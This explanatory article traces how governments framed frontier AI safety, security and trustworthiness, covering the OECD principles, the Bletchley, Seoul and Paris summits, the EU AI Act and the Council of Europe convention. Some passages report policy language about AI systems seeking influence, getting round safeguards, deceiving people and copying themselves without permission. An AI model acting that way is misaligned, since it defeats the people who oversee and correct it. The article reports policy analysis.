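# Frontier AI risks in international diplomacy: how governments have framed safety, security and trustworthiness since 2023

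## What do governments mean by frontier AI, safety, security and trustworthiness?

In international diplomacy on artificial intelligence (AI), governments negotiate common positions and set them out in principles, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions and a few treaties. The first intergovernmental standard dates from 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for all kinds of AI. The key word then was *trustworthy*. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration that singled out the most capable models, and the key word became *safety*. Some governments now prefer *security*. The words overlap, and diplomats often use two of them in one sentence, but the choice of word affects which dangers governments focus on and who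 works on them.

### Frontier AI and its near-synonyms

The diplomatic definition of frontier AI comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models (models that can do a wide variety of tasks, like the ones behind chatbots) which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The declaration doesn't list models or give a way to measure capability. "Today's" is best read as referring to the time when the definition is applied, so the threshold rises as developers release better models. If it referred only to November 2023, a model that merely matched the best of that autumn would still count in 2026. The declaration also covers some narrow AI, meaning systems for one particular field, if its capabilities could cause harm; a program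 for designing proteins might qualify. Common usage has mostly dropped narrow AI, and "frontier AI" now normally means general-purpose models at or beyond the current best.

Because companies need to know whether a law applies to them, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets criteria for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model is equivalent. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

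The aim was close to Bletchley's. The European Commission, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explained that the threshold should capture the most advanced models at a given time, which only a handful of companies were then developing. But the threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, not the model's abilities, so as training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below it. The legislators anticipated this and allowed the Commission to change the threshold. It is still 10^25 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

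The EU's category is also narrower than Bletchley's in that a general-purpose model must display "significant generality", according to the definition reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protein program would therefore fall outside it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional body for privacy specialists, quotes the Act's definition of the risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. That wording ties the risk to what a model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

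The Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies settled on the term "advanced AI systems". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the legally non-binding guiding principles and code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023 for organisations developing such systems. The term sets no threshold, and "system" is broader than "model" because it includes the product that a company builds around the model. The choice of label matters mainly for models just behind the leaders and for small models with a single dangerous skill, since all of these labels would cover the largest developers' flagship models.

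### Trustworthy AI, the older vocabulary

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has at its centre five "values-based" principles. In their present form they are:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy;
3. transparency and explainability;
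4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

The original OECD Recommendation covered safety and security together in one of its five principles. The OECD's members have revised the text twice. In November 2023 they rewrote the definition of an AI system so that it clearly covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 they added misinformation and environmental sustainability, spelled out what developers and users of AI should disclose, and addressed misuse, intentional or not. They also asked for mechanisms, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This is the closest the Recommendation comes to *loss of control*, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

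The OECD's language spread beyond its member countries. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text. By Natorski's count, the OECD Recommendation had 47 adherents by 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, won wider support in 2021 for its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which Natorski calls the first universal instrument on regulating AI. All UNESCO's member states adopted it (the United States was only an observer at the time), though Russia, Iran and others had fought during the talks to keep AI regulation a national matter.

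The OECD's principles describe milder risks than the Bletchley text. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or mass-casualty events, and the risks listed under accountability range from harmful bias to intellectual property rights. This is partly because the OECD defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers both a program that scores loan applications and the most powerful model in the world, so the rules have to address what the two have in common, which is mostly whether people get fair treatment, an explanation and someone to hold accountable. The OECD's members also wanted AI to spread and regarded trust as a condition of that. They hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter" in the world market.

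The date of a document also matters, because its drafters worked from harms they could already see. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this pattern in Britain. A House of Commons committee worried about bias in 2016. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and judged the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". As late as 2022 the government's position was that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

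A policy focused on how AI is used is sound if harm arises from use, but it provides little basis for assessing a model that nobody has used yet. The Bletchley signatories instead wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and traced it to the models' most significant capabilities, which developers did not fully understand. Most of the later disagreement over wording stems from whether governments focus on uses or capabilities.

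### One model, three vocabularies

*AI safety*, in diplomatic use, means preventing serious harm from AI, whether the harm comes from an accident, from misuse or from a system outside human control. *AI security*, in recent government usage, means protection against AI-related threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, and also the protection of the models themselves from theft and tampering. (Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.)

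Suppose a company trains a model that can read the code of widely used software, find flaws that nobody has noticed, and write programs that exploit them. A bank could use the model to repair its own systems, and a criminal could use it to break into them.

A trustworthiness text such as the OECD's applies to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in the life of the system, so both the bank and the developer have duties. They should be open about what the model can and cannot do, keep records that allow someone to trace a decision, manage risk at every stage, and put safeguards in place against misuse. Someone must also be accountable if the model's repair brings down the payroll. These demands are reasonable, but they apply equally to software that ranks job applicants and include no special provisions for models that can break into computers.

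A safety text focuses on the model's ability to find flaws. The Bletchley Declaration places a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of frontier AI, names cybersecurity as a domain of special concern, and calls for safety testing and evaluations. It also encourages developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The developer of the flaw-finding model would therefore need to test how well it can break into systems and whether it might do so without being asked. Governments would need evaluation metrics, testing tools and enough expertise to check the results. The declaration says little that applies to the bank.

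A security text would focus first on the state, and on the developer as the holder of a sensitive asset. It would address whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model, which of the country's own agencies should have it before anyone else, and who abroad may use it. The tools here are vetting, protection against theft and limits on access. In June 2026, the US government limited access by cutting off all foreign nations from the most powerful models of Anthropic, an American developer, for two weeks, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). Such a rule would deny access to a foreign bank that wants to repair its own software, although under the OECD's principles the bank would be an ordinary user with ordinary duties.

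Any of these texts would support some safeguard against criminals, so a change of wording in a communiqué does not prove a change of policy. Who has to act and which verb the text uses are more reliable evidence.

### Declarations, resolutions, pledges and treaties

The same sentence can carry different weight in different kinds of document. Governments endorse a *declaration*, or joint statement, politically, but it does not bind them in law. An OECD recommendation is not binding either, though the OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects that adherents "will do their best". The OECD can also issue Decisions, which bind its members, but it chose a recommendation for AI. Resolutions of the UN General Assembly are also recommendations in most matters, but every member state may vote on them, which normally leaves a public record. Natorski notes, however, that the Assembly adopted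 one AI resolution promoted by the United States and another promoted by China without voting on either.

Some commitments come from companies rather than governments. At the 2024 Seoul summit, a group of technology firms adopted a voluntary pledge, while leaders and ministers issued two separate declarations. Governments wrote the G7's code of conduct, but companies are supposed to follow it.

Summits also produce papers that are easy to mistake for declarations. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain alone, as host, and does not commit its guests to anything. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), published the same day, lists ten countries, the EU and ten company names, including Amazon Web Services and xAI. It does not list China, which had joined the main declaration the day before.

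A *treaty* binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty on AI. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Parties must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and eucrim's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* adds that these measures should vary with how severe and probable the harm is.

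The Council of Europe's convention text (2024) gives trustworthiness language legal force, and its definition of an AI system is the OECD's almost word for word. Its sliding scale of measures leaves room for strictness about frontier models, and the EU has declared it will apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. But a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence is outside it altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the wording of the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned their legal certainty and enforceability. The exemption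 is the larger problem for the flaw-finding model, because a government could place its own use of such a model under national security and then have no obligation to the other parties over that use.

The convention was also not in force by the autumn of 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification does not count towards the required three.

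It is no longer the only AI treaty. The Russian business site Клерк.ру, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), reported on an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement had 29 original signatories and later 38, and China's government keeps the official text. A treaty of that sort sets up a body for cooperation rather than placing duties on developers.

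### Vague wording and missing signatures

Negotiators usually work by consensus, which gives every government a veto over every phrase, so the phrases that survive tend to be those that each side can read in its own way. A December 2023 draft of the convention, in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still has rival versions of one paragraph in brackets. In one, the parties affirm their commitment to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law; in another, they only recognise a need to promote transparency, accountability and technical robustness, among other things. Outsiders rarely learn which government wanted which version. Natorski writes that the states held the most sensitive stage of these talks behind closed doors, at the request of the United States.

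The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" in five places. The most telling is the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, where the qualification applies only to acting. Such wording let the United States and China endorse the same sentence about catastrophic harm, but it also means that a government that signed may disagree nearly as much as one that refused.

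A government's refusal to endorse a statement shows that it preferred standing apart that day to accepting the whole text, but not which clause it objected to or whether it takes the risk lightly. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to endorse the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. Natorski attributes both refusals to its language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the two governments may have had different reasons, so this explanation needs checking against what each of them said. A missing name is even weaker evidence. The list in the Bletchley paper on safety testing cannot show whether China declined or the hosts never asked it, and New Zealand, absent from the original list of the main declaration, joined it on 23 October 2024.

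## How did frontier AI become a subject of diplomacy at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first AI safety summit on 7 June 2023. A week earlier, leading experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. The UK government mentioned their warning when it explained the decision in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. It also promoted Britain, saying that the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, employed 50,000 people in the industry, and could act faster because it had left the EU. A few days later, Alliance News reported in *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) that Sunak was preparing to tell technology leaders he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation.

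Sunak made the argument more fully on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies building AI models were testing them for safety, and that those companies were racing each other and did not always understand what their models could become capable of. He argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he didn't want to regulate yet, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something so poorly understood. Britain would therefore build its own capacity to test models and try to get other countries to agree on what the risks were. This largely explains why the summit sought a joint description of the danger rather than rules.

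He also said that losing control of AI completely was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people did not need to lose sleep over it. He argued for acting because the consequences would be very serious if it did happen, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He was open about the economic motive too, saying that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment.

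### The narrow agenda and its critics

In June 2023 the UK government promised a summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", but by October it had narrowed the scope. Its introduction for participants and the public, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the event to frontier models and a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities. It covered two kinds of risk, which were misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government considered these risks urgent because much more powerful models might arrive soon, with abilities that even their builders could not predict. It also said that misinformation, bias and mass automation were already being addressed in other forums, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7. British officials made the same point to outsiders, according to *UK AI Summit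 Debrief Part 1*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

More than 100 organisations and individuals rejected this reasoning in an open letter published on 30 October by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. They called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a closed-door event that concentrated on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, pointed to harms that were already happening, including algorithms that fire workers, lenders that profile applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. The critics named in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also included Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had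 recently advised the government on data ethics.

Some of the people invited to the summit agreed. Eleven civil society representatives among them signed a separate letter about the harm that existing systems were doing to people's rights and daily lives, as *Bletchley Declaration Deemed More Show Than Substance* recounts. One academic in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* complained that governments knew the present risks, had ways to deal with them, and were using frontier AI as an excuse not to regulate.

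Other critics objected to the word "frontier". An industry body that four AI companies launched in July 2023 had defined frontier models as those that *exceed* the best existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was right about the companies' definition, since no existing model can exceed the best existing model. The British government's definition used "match or exceed", which includes the leading models of the day. Strait's objection still applies to less capable models, including nearly all the systems that the open letter complained of.

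The organisers replied that they were dividing the work and did not mean to rank the harms. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, later told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that he thought unacceptable bias was a safety risk too. One of the Bletchley roundtables covered the risks of bringing frontier AI into society. In its chair's summary, the UK government reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first but noted that work on one set did not exclude work on the other. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a later analysis from a British defence think tank, accepted the organisers' argument and judged that Bletchley complemented the wider discussions at the UN, the OECD and the G20.

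This reply is fair about who was doing what, since the other forums had been at work for years. It is less convincing about political attention, which was what the critics really wanted. The UK government's summary records that participants themselves asked for present harms to receive the same energy and urgency as frontier ones. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign body, complained that public authorities in the UK were already exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale, a problem that research on frontier models would not address.

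Most of the world's governments were also absent. The 28 countries that attended made up about one in seven of the UN's 193 members, and only three (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were in sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers had wanted a small meeting of countries and experts who had "already done thinking in this area", to begin a conversation that others could join. Saqib Bhatti, a junior British technology minister, told the House of Commons that the Bletchley signatories represented most of the world's population, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). That is true, though largely because India and China took part.

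### The invitation to China

In June Sunak had stressed the need to work with like-minded allies, a group that did not obviously include China. British relations with Beijing were poor, and the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act had made them worse. The government invited China anyway because of its standing as a technology superpower, The Independent reported.

Much of the anger over China's invitation came from Sunak's own party, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing regarded AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and pointed to the government's 2020 decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks (quoted in *UK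 insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit (HuffPost UK, *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*).

Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss's doubt about compliance would have been a strong argument against a treaty that required concessions from Britain, but it had less force against a non-binding declaration. Her security argument was better, because governments and companies at Bletchley were going to discuss how to test unreleased models. The organisers seem to have taken it seriously. Dao Insights reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said China was not invited to some sessions, where Britain preferred to work with like-minded countries.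 This is consistent with China's absence from the Bletchley paper on safety testing.

Less than a week before the summit, Sunak could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*. They attended, and China joined the Declaration.

### How the wording of the Bletchley Declaration changed

British officials had circulated a draft in October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from the 16 October version. A comparison with the text that governments endorsed on 1 November shows how two weeks of negotiation changed the draft.

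| Subject | Draft, 16 October 2023 | Final text, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where it comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Weight of the main risks | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Control | systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
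| What developers are building | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The final text kept "catastrophic" and replaced "significant" with "serious", which is if anything stronger. Almost everything else became milder, and the word "dangerous" was removed.

The largest change concerns control. In the draft, an AI system might pursue influence for itself. The final text refers only to a mismatch between what people intended and what the system does (*alignment* is the field's word for making the two agree). A government that finds power-seeking software far-fetched could still sign the final version. The new phrase also covers more ordinary failures, such as a system that follows a badly worded instruction literally, but it gives little idea of what had worried the British drafters. The two texts alone can't show which government asked for the change. The European Commission, at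 least, had pressed for attention to advanced systems escaping control, according to Milligan and Deutsch.

The Bletchley Declaration refers to intent again in its sentence on catastrophe, which describes the possible harm as "either deliberate or unintentional". The governments therefore accepted that a disaster might happen without anyone wanting it. They wrote that there was "potential" for such harm, but not how likely it was. They also admitted that the models' capabilities were "hard to predict", which is striking in a text that both the United States and China endorsed.

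The signatories wrote little about particular harms. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation. A week earlier, Sunak had said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The signatories did not use the word "weapon", and "biotechnology" is the closest the Declaration comes to mentioning that risk.

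### Trustworthiness, developers and states at Bletchley

The critics of the narrow agenda may have influenced the text, which includes their concerns. Before turning to frontier AI, the signatories note that AI already affects housing, employment, education, health and justice. They say that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias, privacy and data protection need attention, and call all of these issues "critically important". But the governments only "welcome" work going on elsewhere on these matters, whereas on frontier risks they "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" and set themselves an agenda.

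Under that agenda, governments are to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies" at home. Each country makes its own policy, and approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. The EU could therefore fulfil this with a binding regulation, and Britain with a testing institute and no law. The signatories also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety, to help developing countries strengthen their own AI capacity, and to meet again in 2024, which is the only commitment with a deadline.

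The Declaration used its strongest language for developers, who it said had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no government undertook to check on them. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the chair's summary. Another proposal was to presume models dangerous until proven safe, perhaps once they passed certain levels of capability. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records that participants in a roundtable on loss of control considered a pause in some aspects of frontier development. None of these ideas entered the Declaration. The summit also produced a plan for governments to help test new models before release, and commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

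### The leaders' declaration at Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three texts, each with a different set of signatories. Commentators who write that "countries agreed at Seoul" often treat them as one.

On the first day, a small group of leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the EU. The countries were the whole G7 and three other rich ones. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts would ask some participants in the leaders' session to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley commitments.

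These leaders described "safety, innovation, and inclusivity" as interrelated goals, and the text as a whole gives less weight to safety as a result. Only one sentence mentions frontier AI, and none mentions catastrophe, misuse or loss of control. The leaders wrote instead about closing digital divides, linguistic and gender diversity, environmentally sustainable technology, and AI that protects democratic values and the rule of law. The Bletchley signatories had not used the phrases "democratic values" or "the rule of law". They had also given developers a "particularly strong responsibility", which became a "particular responsibility" in this text. A reader of this document alone would conclude that governments had lost interest in extreme risk within six months.

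An annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, was more practical. In it, the same eleven signatories supported cooperation among AI safety institutes and other public bodies, and listed steps that "may" follow, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring safety incidents, and building tests together.

### What ministers wrote about severe risk

The next day, 27 countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which contains the detailed language on risk. It used the leaders' three goals as headings, and its section on "safety" covered matters that no earlier summit text had.

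The ministers at Seoul recognised two ways in which a frontier model could pose "severe risks". It might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. The ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, meaning whether it can do so when asked and whether it tends to do so unasked. The idea of a system acting against human control, which negotiators had taken out of the Bletchley draft, thus returned at Seoul in more technical language. The ministers added that they needed more empirical data about the risks from highly "agentic" systems, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

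The ministers' wording has limits that are easy to miss. "Non-state actors" covers terrorists but not a government that uses a model in its own weapons programme. The ministers accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" models, which would exclude military systems and perhaps models that a company keeps for its own use. Their examples of severe risk omit cyberattacks, the first danger the Bletchley signatories had named.

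The other novelty was the *risk threshold*, a level of danger or capability at which someone is meant to take a set action. Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody acted to reduce them. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". In the Statement itself, the ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, and did not write that the thresholds would be shared. This wording did not commit any government to producing a proposal.

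### Who signed, and China's absence

The lists of signatories for the three government texts overlap as follows.

| Governments | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States; EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | yes | no | yes |
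| Brazil, China, Ireland | yes | no | no |
| Mexico | no | no | yes |
| New Zealand | from October 2024 | no | yes |

Chinese representatives attended in person in Seoul and joined the ministers' discussion on safety, according to the UK government's press release. The government said it looked forward to "continued engagement" but did not explain why China was not on the list.

Anything beyond that is speculation. The leaders' passage on democratic values would have been awkward for Beijing, but the hosts may have offered that text only to a small group that excluded China. Democratic language is a weaker explanation for China's absence from the Ministerial Statement, which mentions human rights, as Bletchley did, but not democracy. China might have disliked the ministers' support for outside evaluation of frontier models or their detail on weapons and oversight, or it might have seen little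 use in a text from a Western-led process. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, and a quarrel with the West would not explain Ireland's absence. The list shows that China's support was narrower in May 2024 than in November 2023, but not that China had changed its mind about the risks.

### What the companies promised

China does appear indirectly in the third Seoul text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, because the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai was one of the first 16 companies to make them. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May. Nine of the companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. More organisations had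 joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The companies voluntarily made more definite commitments than any government did. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the French summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, sets out what the framework must contain. A company assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and gives examples. It explains what safeguards it will use and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

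Suppose a company sets its risk threshold at a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and tests show that its new model can. The company may train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers and restrict who has access to it. If testers can still obtain the instructions, the company must not release the model. The clause also covers development, so in the worst case the company would have to stop work on the model.

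The company makes nearly all the judgements in this procedure. It decides what counts as intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, and it may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would themselves create risk. But the companies accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which at least gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe.

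The content was not entirely new, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each already published a policy with the main elements. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted only these three examples at the time of its comparison, *Common Elements*, so most of the 16 companies still had to write such a framework before the French summit.

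## What changed at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the French summit, and 16 companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by then. But France gave most of the agenda to investment, energy, work and public services. It renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, made India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chair, and hosted participants from more than 100 countries at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

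### What the Paris statement kept and dropped

France asked governments to sign a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. It has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and international cooperation on governance.

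Inclusion, a minor theme at Bletchley and one of three goals at Seoul, became the main idea in Paris. Some participants founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to bridge public and private efforts and reduce digital divides, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported. The Paris text was also more concrete about sustainability and jobs than the earlier texts. Signatories welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study its effects on employment. The Bletchley signatories had mentioned employment only in a list of areas AI was already affecting.

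The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement keeps very little of the two earlier declarations, though this paragraph gives Australia's Department of Industry some basis for saying, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, that it builds on them. Of the risks governments had named at Bletchley (cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and problems of control), it includes only disinformation. It does not mention catastrophic harm, frontier models, thresholds, or the two routes to "severe risks" that ministers had identified in Seoul, which were weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

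The French presidency counted 58 signatory countries when the summit closed. Later, Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus the EU and the African Union, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reported 61 countries and regional blocs. The totals differ partly because they include different organisations, though a few governments may also have joined late.

The signatories included China, Brazil and Ireland, the three Bletchley countries that had not joined either government text at Seoul. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries were not among the 58 signatories: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an analysis for RUSI, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes several Bletchley participants as having refused to sign, but this is certain only of the United Kingdom and the United States.

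### The American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the Paris summit on its second day. He said he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities. American AI should be the world's gold standard, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and its growth should be good for workers.

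His case against regulation was mainly economic. He argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if innovators took risks. Overregulation, he said, would deter them and could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). He had the EU in mind, and Newsday reported that he complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. In a clip carried by BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he said nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.

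The danger Vance described came from hostile states. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. The American Bazaar quotes him promising to block such efforts and to protect American AI and chips from theft. This is AI security in the sense governments have recently adopted, rather than the safety that Bletchley was about.

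The speech is a poor explanation for the refusal, because the Paris statement imposes no rules and a government could oppose the EU's AI Act and still sign it. The American government declined to give its reasons, according to Law Gazette. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that Washington had set three conditions: the text could not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is right, France met only the first, since the final text cites UN resolutions and has a passage on energy.

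Natorski's view that the words "inclusive and sustainable" put the Americans off is therefore plausible, though no official American statement confirms it. The first condition suggests that at least one government wanted extreme risk left out, and that the omission did not reflect French preferences alone.

### The British refusal

Natorski's explanation doesn't work for Britain. A government spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated both points in a letter to another peer. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. Britain is therefore unlikely to have objected to the word "sustainable".

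The two governments that refused had opposite objections to the text on global governance. The Americans reportedly found it too multilateral, while the British wanted it to be clearer about how global governance would work.

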